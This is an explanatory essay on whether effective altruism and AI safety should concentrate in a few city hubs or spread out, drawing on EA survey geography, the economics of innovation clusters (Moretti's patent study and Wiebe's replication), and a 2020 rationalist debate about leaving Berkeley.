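# Concentrating or spreading: the debate over city hubs in effective altruism and AI safety

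## How effective altruism and AI safety came to centre on a few cities

Effective altruism is a social movement and a field of study whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time, and then act on the answer. They usually call themselves EAs. Some give to malaria charities, some campaign against factory farming, and some pick careers that might lower the risk of a pandemic. AI safety is a field of research and policy that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing harm on a very large scale, whether because people misuse it or because they lose control of it. *Field Building Projects*, from the Center for AI Safety, gives the aim as reducing societal-scale risks from AI.

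Effective altruism and AI safety overlap, and a third community, the rationalists, overlaps with both. The rationalists grew up around LessWrong, a discussion site that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009. They try to reason better, and many of them came to share Yudkowsky's fear that a machine much smarter than people could destroy humanity. Effective altruists came to that fear more slowly. Global health and poverty dominated their priorities in early surveys, according to Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, but by 2025 the movement's main source of career advice, 80,000 Hours, had turned its whole strategy towards the arrival of human-level AI. Many people in AI safety are academics, civil servants or company engineers who would not call themselves effective altruists or rationalists.

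People in effective altruism and AI safety cluster in the San Francisco Bay Area (mostly Berkeley and San Francisco), London and Oxford, and their presence in Washington DC is growing. Since at least 2018, organisers, researchers and funders have argued over whether to strengthen those few cities or build up many more.

### Oxford and the Bay Area

Oxford became a centre because the founders were there. Toby Ord and William MacAskill, both philosophers at the university, started Giving What We Can in 2009; its members promise at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Two years later the same circle started 80,000 Hours, named after the rough number of working hours in a career, and the Centre for Effective Altruism became the parent organisation of both. In *Some Organisational Changes at the Centre for Effective Altruism*, MacAskill (2016) wrote that the Centre had until then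 run as five largely autonomous teams.

Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival, opened at the university in 2005 and closed in 2024. In June 2024 Effective Ventures, the movement's parent charity, still shared an office with the Global Priorities Institute, another Oxford research group, and it had at times given money to both institutes, according to its *Trustees' Report for the Year Ended 30 June 2024* (2024). Oxford seems to have become a centre without anyone choosing it over other cities. People who wanted to work with the founders moved to where they lived, and each arrival gave others another reason to come.

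The Bay Area has a different history, because most of its early organisations moved there. The LessWrong wiki entry *The SF Bay Area* gives the dates. The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), began in Georgia in 2000 and moved to the Bay Area in February 2005. GiveWell, which looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, completed its move from New York in February 2013. 80,000 Hours announced its move in May 2016 and made it over the following year or so. LessWrong began as a collaboration between people in different places. Of the organisations that people usually credit with making the Bay Area a hub, only the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops on reasoning, started there.

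GiveWell's stated reasons for moving from New York to San Francisco had more to do with donors than colleagues. *GiveWell and Good Ventures* (Karnofsky, 2012) describes how its staff met Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, in 2011. They planned to give away most of their fortune within their lifetimes through a new foundation, Good Ventures. By GiveWell's count, the foundation gave GiveWell's top charities $750,000 in 2011 and $2 million in 2012, and GiveWell had a large part in another $1.1 million of grants in 2012. GiveWell said that moving would let its staff work more closely with Good Ventures and test several supporters' hunch that more major donors were within reach in San Francisco than in New York. The GiveWell team that took up this work later became Open Philanthropy and, in November 2025, Coefficient Giving. One of the field's largest funders therefore developed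 in the Bay Area partly because GiveWell, then a small charity, had moved there to be near a donor.

Workshops then drew individuals to the Bay Area. CFAR reported in 2017 that, among participants whose expected impact it judged to have risen, 29 per cent had moved there because of CFAR, compared with 7 per cent of the rest. These figures don't show whether moving raised participants' impact or whether the keenest participants were more likely to move.

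By this time the Bay Area was also the centre of AI research, with OpenAI, Google, Stanford and Berkeley, and it would probably have become the main place for AI safety even if MIRI had stayed in Georgia. Some organisations did reconsider being there. 80,000 Hours, a small team, returned to the UK in 2019, about three years after leaving it. MIRI later considered moving out of the Bay Area but decided against it.

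### Where the people live

The main record of where EAs live is the EA Survey, which the research organisation Rethink Priorities analyses. In 2019 it had 162 respondents in the Bay Area, 134 in London, 95 in New York, 66 in and around Boston and 44 in Oxford. About a quarter of respondents named no city, so the Bay Area's share was somewhere between 6.5 and 8.5 per cent and London's between 5.5 and 7.5 per cent. Both shares are large relative to population. About 2 per cent of Americans live in the Bay Area, but 21.5 per cent of American EAs did. Still, at least five respondents in six lived in neither place.

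The 414 people who put themselves in the top category of engagement were more concentrated. Of these, 62 lived in the Bay Area, 38 in London, 25 in Oxford and only 14 in New York. Almost a third lived in the Bay Area, London, Oxford or Cambridge. Blackpool, an English seaside town, came eleventh in the world with six people, almost certainly because of the EA Hotel, a house where EAs could live while working on their projects. But the questionnaire gave "working at an EA organisation" and "helping to lead a group" as examples of top engagement, which made it easier for people who lived near such organisations to qualify. The figures for the most engaged therefore reflect, to a fair extent, where EA employers are.

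London has since passed the Bay Area in its share of survey respondents. In *EA Survey 2024*, Elsey and Moss report that 6.7 per cent of respondents were in London, 5.7 per cent in the Bay Area, 3.8 per cent in Washington and 3.3 per cent in New York, and that a majority of EAs live outside the major hubs. The most engaged people are still concentrated in certain cities, with 72 per cent of respondents in Oxford, 51 per cent in Washington and 49 per cent in London placing themselves in the top category of engagement. Like Elsey and Moss, I would be wary of treating the Bay Area's lower share as evidence of decline, because a city's percentage varies with how hard its local leaders press people to take the survey.

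Among people who joined in the movement's first years, 85 to 91 per cent lived in the United States or the United Kingdom when they answered the 2020 survey, while at least half of those who joined in 2017 or later lived elsewhere. Rethink Priorities' *EAS2020 Geography* offers two possible explanations, which would call for opposite policies. The movement may have spread, or early joiners from other countries may have had more time to move to America and Britain, in which case later joiners will follow them.

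These figures all have gaps. People in big cities probably answer the survey more often than isolated EAs in small towns, because they hear about it from friends and groups. Only about 7 per cent of respondents in 2024 were from low- and middle-income countries. The survey also misses people in AI safety who do not consider themselves EAs.

Recent counts of AI safety workers group them by employer, not by city. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the field has about 1,100 full-time workers, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. Grouping the larger technical employers by the city of their main office gives a rough geography. Of the 620 technical staff listed, 138 work for organisations based in Berkeley or San Francisco (Anthropic, METR, Goodfire, Constellation, Redwood Research and the Center for Human-Compatible AI), and 89 work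 for organisations based in London (the UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, Conjecture and the London Initiative for Safe AI). Google DeepMind's 30 are spread across both sides of the Atlantic. The list also gives the European AI Office in Brussels a staff of 50, though people seldom name Brussels as one of the field's hubs.

These numbers are rough. The list includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. An academic who works on technical safety objected that counting people at AI safety organisations leaves out the many researchers who do the same work under another label, and the compiler agreed. The figure of 40 for Anthropic also looks low. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) analysed three years of advertisements on the 80,000 Hours job board and found 253 for jobs at Anthropic and 215 for jobs at the UK AI Security Institute.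 One company with its headquarters in San Francisco and one government body in London therefore placed about 13 per cent of the advertisements, though many jobs never reach the board. Better counts are hard to make. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026), from an attempt to map the whole field, describes one funder who appeared on the rosters of four organisations, and charities that spend perhaps a fifth of their effort on AI.

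### Three things people call a hub

Much of the argument is confused because people use "hub" to mean a city with jobs, a city with an active local group, or a shared office.

People move for jobs. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with established AI safety researchers, offered its summer 2026 places in Berkeley, in London or remotely, depending on the mentor's preference. A *hub* here means a city where enough people and organisations in the field work that newcomers move there to join them. *Scaling AI Safety in Europe* identifies only two main hubs for AI safety research, around Berkeley and London.

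A city can have an active EA group but few EA jobs, or many jobs but a weak group. In 2024, only 21.9 per cent of American survey respondents and 25.8 per cent of British ones belonged to a local EA group, against 40 to 80 per cent in many other countries. Among large cities, London and especially the Bay Area had low membership. Elsey and Moss point out that part of this gap is an artefact, because in a small country the group leader may give the survey to every member, and the group may be the only way to meet other EAs. People who spend all day with EA colleagues may also feel less need for an evening meetup.

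The newest meaning of "hub" is a shared office. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* uses the word for co-working spaces for people in AI safety, such as Constellation in Berkeley, Mox in San Francisco and LISA in London, and proposes opening more of them in cities with plenty of technical workers. *AI Safety Hub Free Agency* presents as models local organisations in Singapore and Lisbon that have "AI Safety Hub" in their names. Someone who calls for more hubs may therefore want a rented office or another centre like Berkeley, and a funder can't estimate the cost of one from the cost of the other.

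### Size and density

Even for cities with jobs, a headcount can be a misleading guide to how easily EAs meet. London had three times as many survey respondents as Oxford in 2019, but it has about sixty times as many inhabitants and covers some 1,570 square kilometres to Oxford's 46. There were about 1.5 respondents per 100,000 people in London and 29 per 100,000 in Oxford. If EAs were spread evenly across each city, two picked at random would live about 20 kilometres apart in London and less than 4 in Oxford. EAs in London probably cluster in a few neighbourhoods, which would make the real gap smaller. It is still large enough that EAs in Oxford can expect to run into each other in the street, while those in London mostly have to arrange to meet.

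An organisation that wants to hire cares about how many suitable people live within commuting distance, and London has by far the most. Density matters more to someone who hopes for chance conversations.

The size of a hub depends on where one draws its boundary. London, Oxford and Cambridge together had 199 survey respondents in 2019, more than the Bay Area's 162, and the triangle between them covers roughly as much ground as the whole Bay Area. An employer might treat the three cities as one labour market, but socially they looked more like three communities, since each mostly advertised its events to its own members. Most EAs in the Bay Area, by contrast, lived in a much smaller area around San Francisco, Berkeley and Oakland.

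### Who chooses

Individuals decide whether to move, organisations decide where to open an office, and funders decide which cities to fund. These decisions require different information, and no one decides where the community as a whole should live.

A person thinking of moving needs to know how much their work would improve, and whether a few long visits would bring most of the gain. They then have to weigh that against rent, visas, and leaving family and friends. People who moved and stayed are a poor guide, because those whose move went badly have often gone home.

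An organisation choosing a city needs to know whom it could hire there, whether its current staff would move, and how much it would gain from being near its funders and the people it wants to influence. GiveWell's choice in 2012 was unusually easy because one very large donor was based where it was considering moving.

The choice between concentrating and spreading is hardest for funders, because a grant in one city changes what happens in others. An office in Lisbon may bring in people who would otherwise have done nothing, or it may keep at home a researcher who would have done better work in London. To tell which, a funder has to know what the same people would have done without the money. A researcher can also be right to leave Lisbon for London even though the organiser who trained them is right to count the move as a loss. The question becomes more pressing as the movement grows, because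 more people will have to decide where to live. The Centre for Effective Altruism has paid local organisers since 2018, and *CEA is growing again* describes its plan to prepare during 2026 for a step change in growth from 2027.

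## What economics says about clusters and productivity

A funder who wants to know whether a researcher would do better work in London than in Lisbon needs an estimate of agglomeration economies, the productivity gains people or firms get from being near others. Economists have studied these gains since the nineteenth century, first in factory towns and later in high-tech industry. The most detailed evidence comes from inventors in the United States, because a patent records who invented something, in what field, when, and where the inventor lived. In *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, Moretti (2021) used these records to estimate how much an inventor gains from a larger cluster, and later work relies heavily on his estimate. In 2026 another economist showed that two of the paper's main pieces of evidence did not hold up.

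### Why being near others might help

The English economist Alfred Marshall set out the main explanations in 1890, and economists still use a version of his list. People in a cluster share suppliers and facilities, find jobs that suit them better, and learn from their neighbours.

Clusters let organisations share specialists and equipment that none could support alone. A lawyer who handles only semiconductor patents can earn a living in a city with two hundred chip companies but not in a city with one. The Diamond Light Source, a machine in Oxfordshire that produces very bright X-rays, costs far more than any one laboratory could pay. According to Moretti, the economists Helmers and Overman found that it drew related research to the area and raised research output within 25 kilometres. The nearest equivalents in AI safety are probably the shared offices in Berkeley and London.

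Employers and workers find better matches in larger labour markets. A laboratory that needs someone who knows both cryptography and chip design will settle for a poor fit in a town with five candidates, but will probably find the right person in a city with five hundred. Workers in a large city can also join riskier ventures more easily, because if a start-up fails, they can find other jobs without moving house.

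Marshall's best-known remark is that in an industrial district "the mysteries of the trade become no mysteries", because people pass on ideas in ordinary talk. Moretti found some support for this in patent citations. Inventors in larger clusters made more citations per patent, and a larger share of the patents they cited came from their own city, which suggests that they knew more about recent work, especially local work.

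The source of the productivity gain from clusters matters because some of their benefits survive dispersal better than others. A funder can pay for a second shared office, but can't easily give a small city a large job market. Learning is somewhere in between, since people can visit and call each other. But cheap communication had not loosened the clusters by 2007, when the ten largest American clusters in computer science held 69 per cent of the field's inventors, a larger share than in 1971. The exact source of the gain is hard to determine, according to *Innovation Spillovers across U.S. Tech Clusters*, though much of the literature points to the local spread of knowledge.

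### The arithmetic of splitting a cluster

Economists usually fold all of these channels into one formula:

y = A × S^α

Here y is one person's output, S is the number of people in the local cluster of their field, and A is everything else that affects output, such as talent, money and management. The exponent α is the cluster-size elasticity, the percentage change in a person's output when the cluster grows by one per cent. Moretti's main estimate of α is 0.0676, so a person in a cluster 10 per cent larger would produce about 0.65 per cent more.

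If a field with one cluster splits it into two equal halves, each person's output changes by a factor of 2^−0.0676, or 0.954, a loss of 4.6 per cent. If it splits the cluster into ten equal parts, the factor is 10^−0.0676, or 0.856, a loss of about 14 per cent. Two hundred researchers would lose the equivalent of nine colleagues' work in the first case and about 29 in the second. Supporters of large hubs have pointed to losses of this kind. A field would also have to accept them if it spread people out to protect against a disaster in one city.

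These losses are calculated for a fixed number of people. A second city could offset its loss by bringing in people who would otherwise have stayed out of the field. At this elasticity, two equal cities match the output of a single one once the total headcount is about 4.5 per cent higher, and ten cities match it at about 16 per cent, provided the additional people are as good as the rest. A much larger elasticity would require more additional people.

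### What Moretti measured

Moretti's data cover about 4.2 million American patents that were filed between 1971 and 2007 and later granted. He concentrated on 109,846 "star" inventors, those in the top tenth by number of patents over the period, because they patent often enough to follow from year to year. He divided the country into 179 cities, counting the stretch from Santa Rosa to San Jose as one, and divided patents into five broad research fields. A cluster is one field in one city, such as computer science in Seattle. If four people share a patent, each gets credit for a quarter of it.

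Gifted people may prefer big clusters, so simply comparing big and small clusters would be misleading. Moretti therefore compared each inventor's output at different times, and made a similar adjustment for their employers. He also gave each city its own baseline for each year, which removes anything that helps all of a city's inventors equally, such as a new airport or better schools. The remaining variation comes mostly from inventors who moved and from local fields that grew or shrank.

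The elasticity of 0.0676 has a standard error of 0.0139, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.04 to 0.095. The estimate implies that a computer scientist who moved from the median cluster in 2007 (Gainesville, Florida) to one at the 75th percentile (Richmond, Virginia) would produce 12 per cent more patents a year. The Bay Area had 867 times as many computer-science inventors as Gainesville, and by the same formula a move there would raise output by nearly 60 per cent, though that is a large extrapolation.

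The productivity gain from clusters went to the most prolific inventors. When Moretti included all inventors, the elasticity of productivity with respect to cluster size was too small to distinguish from zero. It grew as he narrowed the sample towards the top 0.5 per cent. However, he identified top inventors by their lifetime patents, including those they filed after moving. If a good location makes some people prolific, then their place in that group is partly a result of where they live.

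The gain also came mostly from people in the same field. The size of a city's other research fields made no measurable difference on average, although semiconductor inventors did benefit from local computer scientists. It is unclear how this applies to AI safety, because a safety researcher in San Francisco is in a cluster of a few hundred people if the field is AI safety and of many thousands if it is AI.

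A single employer can account for much of a cluster. Moretti calculated that Microsoft's presence raised the output of other firms' computer scientists in Seattle by about 8 per cent, while Cisco's did so by only 0.2 per cent in the much larger Bay Area cluster.

### Rochester after Kodak

Moretti's most vivid evidence is the collapse of the high-tech cluster in Rochester, New York. In 1996, Kodak, the camera-film company, employed about half of the city's inventors. Then digital photography destroyed its market. The number of Kodak inventors in the city fell from 1,254 in 1997 to 204 ten years later, and Rochester's whole high-tech cluster shrank by about half relative to other cities. Because the cause was a change in world technology that had little to do with Rochester, the episode resembles an experiment.

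Moretti excluded Kodak's own inventors and everyone who worked on photography, because the slump had hit them directly. He followed the remaining inventors who had lived in Rochester in 1996 and were still patenting in 2007, wherever they lived by then. Their output fell by about a fifth relative to that of inventors elsewhere. When he compared the average inventor outside Kodak at the two dates, without following the same people, the fall was only 6 to 9 per cent. He suspected that good inventors laid off by Kodak had joined other local firms and raised the average. Even the smaller figures imply an elasticity of 0.13 to 0.23, two to three times his main estimate.

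Moretti calls this "by no means direct proof" of spillovers, and one city can't provide such proof because anything else that went wrong in Rochester after 1996 would also affect the figures. Xerox, another big local employer, had troubles in those years too, though the result barely changed when he excluded its inventors. A sudden collapse may also do harm that being small does not, since people lose collaborators and customers they depended on. The Rochester figures may therefore be better evidence about losing a hub's main employer than about building a hub half the size.

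### What the country loses if clusters are equal

Moretti also asked what would happen to the total number of patents if every city had the same number of inventors in each field. Suppose, for example, that one city has 90 inventors, another has 10, and both have the same A. If 40 people move so that each city has 50, the 10 inventors already in the smaller city become 11.5 per cent more productive, while the 90 who started in the larger one become 3.9 per cent less productive. Because the second group is nine times as large, total output falls by about 2.6 per cent.

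Moretti calculates that the United States would have lost about 11 per cent of all its patents in 2007 (11.20 per cent in the text of the working paper, 11.07 in its abstract). Computer science would have lost 13 per cent. Computer scientists in the Bay Area would have become 23 per cent less productive, and those in Memphis 23 per cent more productive.

He adds that closing only half of the gap between each city and the average would reduce output by just 2.5 per cent, which would make the loss from moderate dispersal very small. That figure doesn't follow from the formula. A cluster's total output is proportional to S^(1+α), which curves upwards, so going halfway to equality must cause at least half of the full loss. By the formula, the halfway figure should be above 5 per cent. In the two-city example, a move from 90 and 10 to 70 and 30 already causes 2.0 of the 2.6 per cent loss. One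 possible explanation is that the calculation still weighted each city by its original number of inventors after some of them had moved.

### Two tests and their correction

All of this depends on whether large clusters cause higher output or merely go with it. Moretti offered two general tests besides Rochester.

Employers in Silicon Valley may be good at spotting inventors elsewhere who are about to do their best work and would have patented more even if they hadn't moved. Moretti checked for this with an event study, which tracks inventors' output for five years before and after they move. If big clusters were hiring rising stars, output should start to climb before the move. He found no climb beforehand and a jump in the year of the move, most of which lasted. He conceded that this might look surprisingly fast, but noted that research projects in fields such as software often take only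 a few months.

Local conditions could also raise cluster size and output together. If a state subsidises biotech, its firms hire more biologists and also buy better equipment, which makes it look as if the extra biologists made each other more productive. Economists deal with this by looking for an instrument, something that affects an inventor's output only by changing the size of the cluster. Moretti used companies with laboratories in several cities. In 1996 Microsoft had three computer-science inventors in Boston and was expanding across the country. Its growth elsewhere would tend to predict growth in Boston too, but had nothing to do with conditions there. If Boston inventors at other firms then patented more, the larger cluster was the likely reason. This test gave elasticities of 0.04 to 0.06, close to his main result.

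Michael Wiebe, an economist, re-ran Moretti's data and code and found that neither test did what Moretti had described. The *American Economic Review*, which had published the original paper, accepted his comment, *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, in 2026. According to Wiebe (2026), the event study's code estimated the effect in the year of the move from cluster size in every year, rather than from the change in cluster size that comes from moving. The apparent jump was therefore largely the general correlation between cluster size and patents. When Wiebe used the difference in size between the old and new clusters, he found no effect.

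The instrument should have measured year-to-year changes within each city, but the code did not sort the data by city, so it subtracted one city's figure from another's. After Wiebe corrected this, the estimates were no longer statistically different from zero.

He notes that the null result in the event study is consistent with cluster size having no effect, but could also come from errors in the recorded moves, because false moves dilute any real effect. The appendix to his comment describes errors that could create false moves. The patent database assigns Fremont, California, to three different economic areas, so an inventor who never left Fremont could appear to have moved. The cleaning code also deleted suffixes from names, which merged at least one father and son, Paul H. Hamisch Sr. and Jr., into a single inventor.

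Moretti's code produces a slightly different dataset each time it runs, which explains why his paper gives the main elasticity as 0.0676, 0.0669 and 0.0662 in different places. With a stable version of the data, Wiebe still found the underlying correlation, with an elasticity of 0.0588. None of the ten problems he documents concerns the Rochester analysis, although that analysis uses the same patent records.

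Wiebe writes in *Moretti replication published in AER* that he came to the paper when Coefficient Giving hired him to do a small extension of it. The paper, he says, was the funder's main evidence on technology clusters when it made grants on housing policy. Clusters matter to housing policy because, if people are more productive in large ones, rules that limit building there keep out workers who would have gained by moving, and the whole economy loses. Wiebe writes only about the housing grants and gives no sign that the estimate guided the funder's choice of cities for AI safety.

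Moretti does not seem to have published a reply. Wiebe says that Moretti never answered a July 2023 email about the event study, but later refereed the comment and gave useful feedback.

### Corrections that point in opposite directions

Some of Wiebe's smaller corrections make large clusters look better. Moretti had reported about the same elasticity in clusters of all sizes. Wiebe found that the regression had left out a term, which forced small and large clusters to start from the same level of output. With the term included, the elasticity is 0.019 in the smallest quarter of clusters and 0.143 in the largest. These estimates suggest that large clusters gain much more from growing slightly than the smallest ones, which gain almost nothing.

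The estimated loss of patents from equalising clusters rises accordingly. Wiebe puts it at 9 per cent if the elasticity is the same everywhere, and at 24 or 35 per cent if it varies with cluster size, depending on how he groups the clusters. All these figures assume the elasticity is causal, which his main results put in doubt.

Other corrections make large clusters look worse. Moretti had found that large clusters produced more patents and better ones, as measured by how often later patents cited them. The finding about quality depended on how he handled patents that nobody cited. Zero has no logarithm, so he added 0.00001 to each figure before taking logs, which in effect treated the step from no citations to some as a change of about 40,000 per cent. Wiebe used a method that counts the step from zero citations to one like the step from one to two, and he corrected the way the code shared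 out citations among co-inventors. With both changes, a one per cent larger cluster went with about 0.08 per cent fewer citations per patent.

When Wiebe weighted patents by citations, his estimate of the national loss from making clusters equal in size, with all inventors included, fell from 32 to 12 per cent, close to Moretti's original figure. He suggests that firms in big clusters may file more weak patents for use in lawsuits. If so, there is no strong reason to expect the same in a field that doesn't file patents. But a place can also produce more papers or projects without producing more of value.

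He also calculated the elasticity for the 90% of inventors Moretti left out of the main analysis. It is −0.035, and most negative in the smallest clusters. If that is causal, a larger cluster crowds out ordinary inventors even as it helps the best ones. For a movement that wants to bring in newcomers, the average gain to top inventors would then be a poor guide to what most of those newcomers could expect from a move.

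### Evidence from state taxes

Murata and Nakajima (2026), in *Marshall meets Bartik*, used differences and changes in American states' tax rates on high earners to test whether the arrival of top inventors causes local inventors to patent more. When New Jersey raises its top rate, for example, some of its best inventors become more likely to leave for other states. They predicted how many top inventors each local area would receive because of taxes elsewhere, and compared those predictions with how much the inventors already living there patented. Their main assumption is that a tax rate in New Jersey affects patents in Santa Clara only through the people who move.

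Murata and Nakajima studied patents from 1977 to 2009 and counted 9,178 moves by top inventors, whom they defined as the top 5 per cent over the previous ten years. One additional top inventor raised the patents of local inventors by 6 per cent. The gain was 4 per cent among local inventors who worked for a different organisation from the newcomer and had never shared a patent with them. Murata and Nakajima read this as evidence that ideas travel through a place ("knowledge in the air") and not only within a company ("knowledge in the lab").

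These percentages are not elasticities and can't go into the formula above. The average area in the data received 0.39 top inventors a year, so one more is a very large change for most places. The Santa Clara area, which received 724 over the period, could not plausibly have gained 6 per cent from each. The result does support the direction of the effect. It also suggests that a single strong researcher can matter a lot to a small place, which seems to conflict with Wiebe's finding that small clusters gain little from growth. The two findings could both be true if who joins matters more than how many do. Moretti thought so too, but the evidence was mixed when Wiebe corrected that part of the analysis.

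### Rents and salaries

Large clusters are expensive, so higher output alone doesn't settle where to put an organisation. *Place-Based Productivity and Costs in Science* (Gruber, Johnson and Moretti, 2022) compares salaries, land values and rents in 133 American cities from 2010 to 2015 with Moretti's estimate of the gain in patents. Walsh reports in *Tech hubs are expensive, but (mostly) worth it, research finds* that a city with 10 per cent more scientists had on average 0.67 per cent more patents per scientist but only 0.11 per cent higher costs.

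Productivity rises at a fairly steady rate as clusters grow, but costs rise faster and faster, mostly because of property. In the most concentrated places, including the Bay Area and Boston, gains and costs are nearly equal. Simon Johnson, one of the three economists, told Walsh that this was good news for Kendall Square, the biotech district near MIT, "but not if real estate prices rise to San Francisco levels."

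Gruber and colleagues' result is perhaps the most practical in the literature for a charity that pays Bay Area salaries out of donations, since it suggests that the same money would buy about as much research in a medium-sized hub. But it has the same weaknesses as Moretti's estimate, which it relies on, and Wiebe's corrections push it in both directions. If the elasticity is higher in the largest clusters, the Bay Area offers more for its rents than Gruber and colleagues allowed. If cluster size doesn't cause higher output, a funder who pays those rents gets nothing extra for them. The calculation also omits what a group gains from being near a particular company or donor, which was GiveWell's reason for moving to San Francisco.

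### How far the estimates carry

Moretti's elasticity is fairly modest for the field, falling below the middle of the range in a review of 34 earlier studies that he cites. Work on French employees implies an elasticity of about 0.03, and one study of American manufacturing implies 0.2. Moretti notes that some studies find no positive spillovers, such as Waldinger's work on scientists in Germany whose colleagues the Nazi government had dismissed. Those scientists were academics, so they may resemble AI safety researchers more than the corporate inventors in the patent data do.

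The table applies the formula to the range of estimates. It assumes that nobody joins or leaves the field and that the elasticity stays the same as the clusters shrink.

| Source of the estimate | Elasticity | Loss per person, two equal halves | Loss per person, ten equal parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No causal effect | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| French employees | 0.029 | 2.0% | 6.5% |
| Moretti, main estimate | 0.0676 | 4.6% | 14.4% |
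| Wiebe, largest quarter of clusters | 0.143 | 9.4% | 28.1% |
| Rochester, highest estimate | 0.232 | 14.9% | 41.4% |

It is well established that inventors concentrate in a few expensive cities, and that the most prolific of them patent more when the cluster around them is larger. The cluster probably causes some of the difference, though this is no longer well established. The evidence from Rochester, the tax study and the X-ray machine supports a causal effect, and each would have to be wrong for a separate reason. The size of the effect is much less certain, especially in the largest clusters, where Wiebe's corrected elasticity is twice Moretti's and may not be causal.

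Applying any of these numbers to effective altruism or AI safety is difficult mainly because people there produce different things. London's AI safety hub is large enough for the comparison. A rough calculation from Moretti's figures suggests that the median computer-science cluster in 2007 had only about seven inventors who patented that year, so the 89 technical staff at London's safety organisations would count as a large cluster. But a patent belongs to a company, and its contents stay secret until publication, so hearing about a rival's work over lunch is very useful. AI safety researchers post most of their papers online for free, which probably weakens the gain from learning what others have already done. Free papers are less of a substitute for the conversations in which people decide what to work on, or for the large job market that helps them find the right employer.

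## The case for a few large hubs, and why an established hub is hard to move

AI safety researchers can read each other's papers anywhere, so supporters of large hubs usually point to jobs, funders, chance meetings and closeness to the AI companies as reasons to live in the same city. They set out many of these reasons in 2020, when rationalists in Berkeley discussed whether to leave together.

The pandemic prompted rationalists in Berkeley to discuss moving their community. They had complained about the city, especially its rents, for as long as they had lived there, but had never agreed on where to go. In September 2020 Claire, a rationalist who worked at MIRI, argued on LessWrong that if the community was ever going to move, this was the time, because work had gone remote, tenants could get out of expensive leases, and most of the shared houses she knew had moved or dissolved. Readers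 proposed Austin, Berlin, Madison, a Finnish city near the Arctic Circle and a county in Wyoming with about 2,000 inhabitants. Claire started a spreadsheet of nearly 1,500 cells to compare the candidates. In *Location Discussion Takeaways*, published that November, she recommended staying in the Bay Area.

She did so reluctantly. She disliked living there more than most rationalists did, and would have moved everyone to Oxford if she could have done it by magic. But she thought a thriving in-person community mattered more than her feelings about the city, and that trying to move it might destroy it.

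### Jobs and hiring

Claire counted about 30 shared rationalist houses in Berkeley and 8 in San Francisco. Assuming five people to a house and guessing that half the community lived in such houses, she estimated that the community had 380 people. She thought the true figure was 400 or more, partly because the 2019 winter solstice celebration had sold nearly 300 tickets. An employer in Berkeley could therefore recruit from several hundred people who already shared its aims. Claire and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had each worked at four rationalist or effective altruist organisations, and she thought this was possible only because so many people lived in one area. New people also kept moving there for technology jobs or to study at the university, whether or not they had heard of rationalism.

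Scott Alexander, whose blog has many readers in the community, called the Bay Area a terrible place to live in many ways, but thought MIRI could more easily persuade a top programmer to move there than to Montevideo, Blackpool or Phoenix. He added that occasional LessWrong readers who might become more involved are more likely to live in the Bay Area than anywhere else the community could move.

A big city also makes it easier to quit a job. Claire quotes Adam Scholl as saying that people in the Bay Area have "more lines of retreat", because a programmer who leaves a rationalist organisation there can find another well-paid job without moving house or losing friends. Claire feared that if MIRI moved to the countryside, where there would be nothing else for rationalists, only people ready to commit completely would come, and they might be afraid to leave. Economists also say that a large labour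 market lets workers take risks, but Claire was worried too about what happens inside an organisation whose staff have nowhere else to go.

The case for hubs doesn't depend on employers requiring their own staff to work in one room, but a member of the LessWrong team has defended that separately. The argument is that remote work goes best when people need little coordination. Organisations that work on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) need a lot, because most are small and short of managers, and their researchers still disagree about basic questions. The obvious reply is that an employer who believes it is working on the most important problem in history should put up with some inconvenience to hire a good researcher who can't move.

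### The meeting that revived LessWrong

Claire's best example of a chance meeting is the revival of LessWrong. The site had faded by the mid-2010s, and Habryka led the rebuilding. He thought it very unlikely that he would have started if he hadn't known Vaniver, another LessWrong user, socially. Both had moved to the Bay Area because MIRI and CFAR were there. Claire suspected there were other such stories, but this was the only one she felt confident telling.

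Vaniver replied that he had laid the groundwork while living in Austin, Texas. Meeting people in person had probably kept him caring about the site, but he had met them by flying to CFAR reunions and solstice celebrations. In October 2016 he moved to the Bay Area to work for MIRI. He remembered Habryka settling on the project a couple of months later, at an 80,000 Hours New Year's party. Living in the same city made it easy for the two of them to meet the other people whose support they needed. But their meetings with Yudkowsky were mostly by appointment, and Vaniver wasn't sure how much worse video calls would have been.

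The story is good evidence that people need to meet, but weaker evidence that they need to live in the same city, since Vaniver stayed interested in LessWrong for years with only occasional flights. It is also a single success, and nobody has a list of the projects that began at conferences, or of those that never began because the right two people both lived in Berkeley but were busy socializing with others.

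Habryka went further and suspected that the rationalist community as a whole basically wouldn't exist without Berkeley. Claire wasn't sure, since local groups might have mattered more without one dominant city. Vaniver also doubted it. He thought that if MIRI had always been in Oxford, there would still have been communities in New York, Boston, Seattle and the Bay Area, and some of them might have been healthier. In his view, having every organisation in one place would help the community get work done, but having a healthy group near every major university would help it recruit.

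Some of the benefits come from life outside work. Claire thought that close friends and partners make people stable enough to do difficult jobs, and she cited an old argument of Yudkowsky's that being near others who share a cause strongly motivates people. Another participant said that an organisation that sets up far from other single rationalists may only be able to hire people who are already married.

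### Funders and AI companies

GiveWell moved to San Francisco to be near a donor, and newer organisations have a similar reason to choose the Bay Area, which has the largest concentration of funders and colleagues. A LessWrong commenter argued that even funders with no prejudice will tend to favour people nearby, because distant partners are slightly more trouble to deal with and because willingness to move to the centre is a weak sign of seriousness. Others in the community concluded that it was futile to try to start and sustain a project anywhere else.

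A member of the team that opened the Lightcone office, a Berkeley workspace for people in AI safety, effective altruism and rationalism, wrote that he would love to build campuses in other cities. He imagined perhaps 500 people in the Bay Area after five or ten years, and hubs of 200, 100 or 50 elsewhere. But he saw a chicken-and-egg problem, because the Bay Area already had organisations that could fill an office, while people in New York wanted an office but mostly lacked such organisations.

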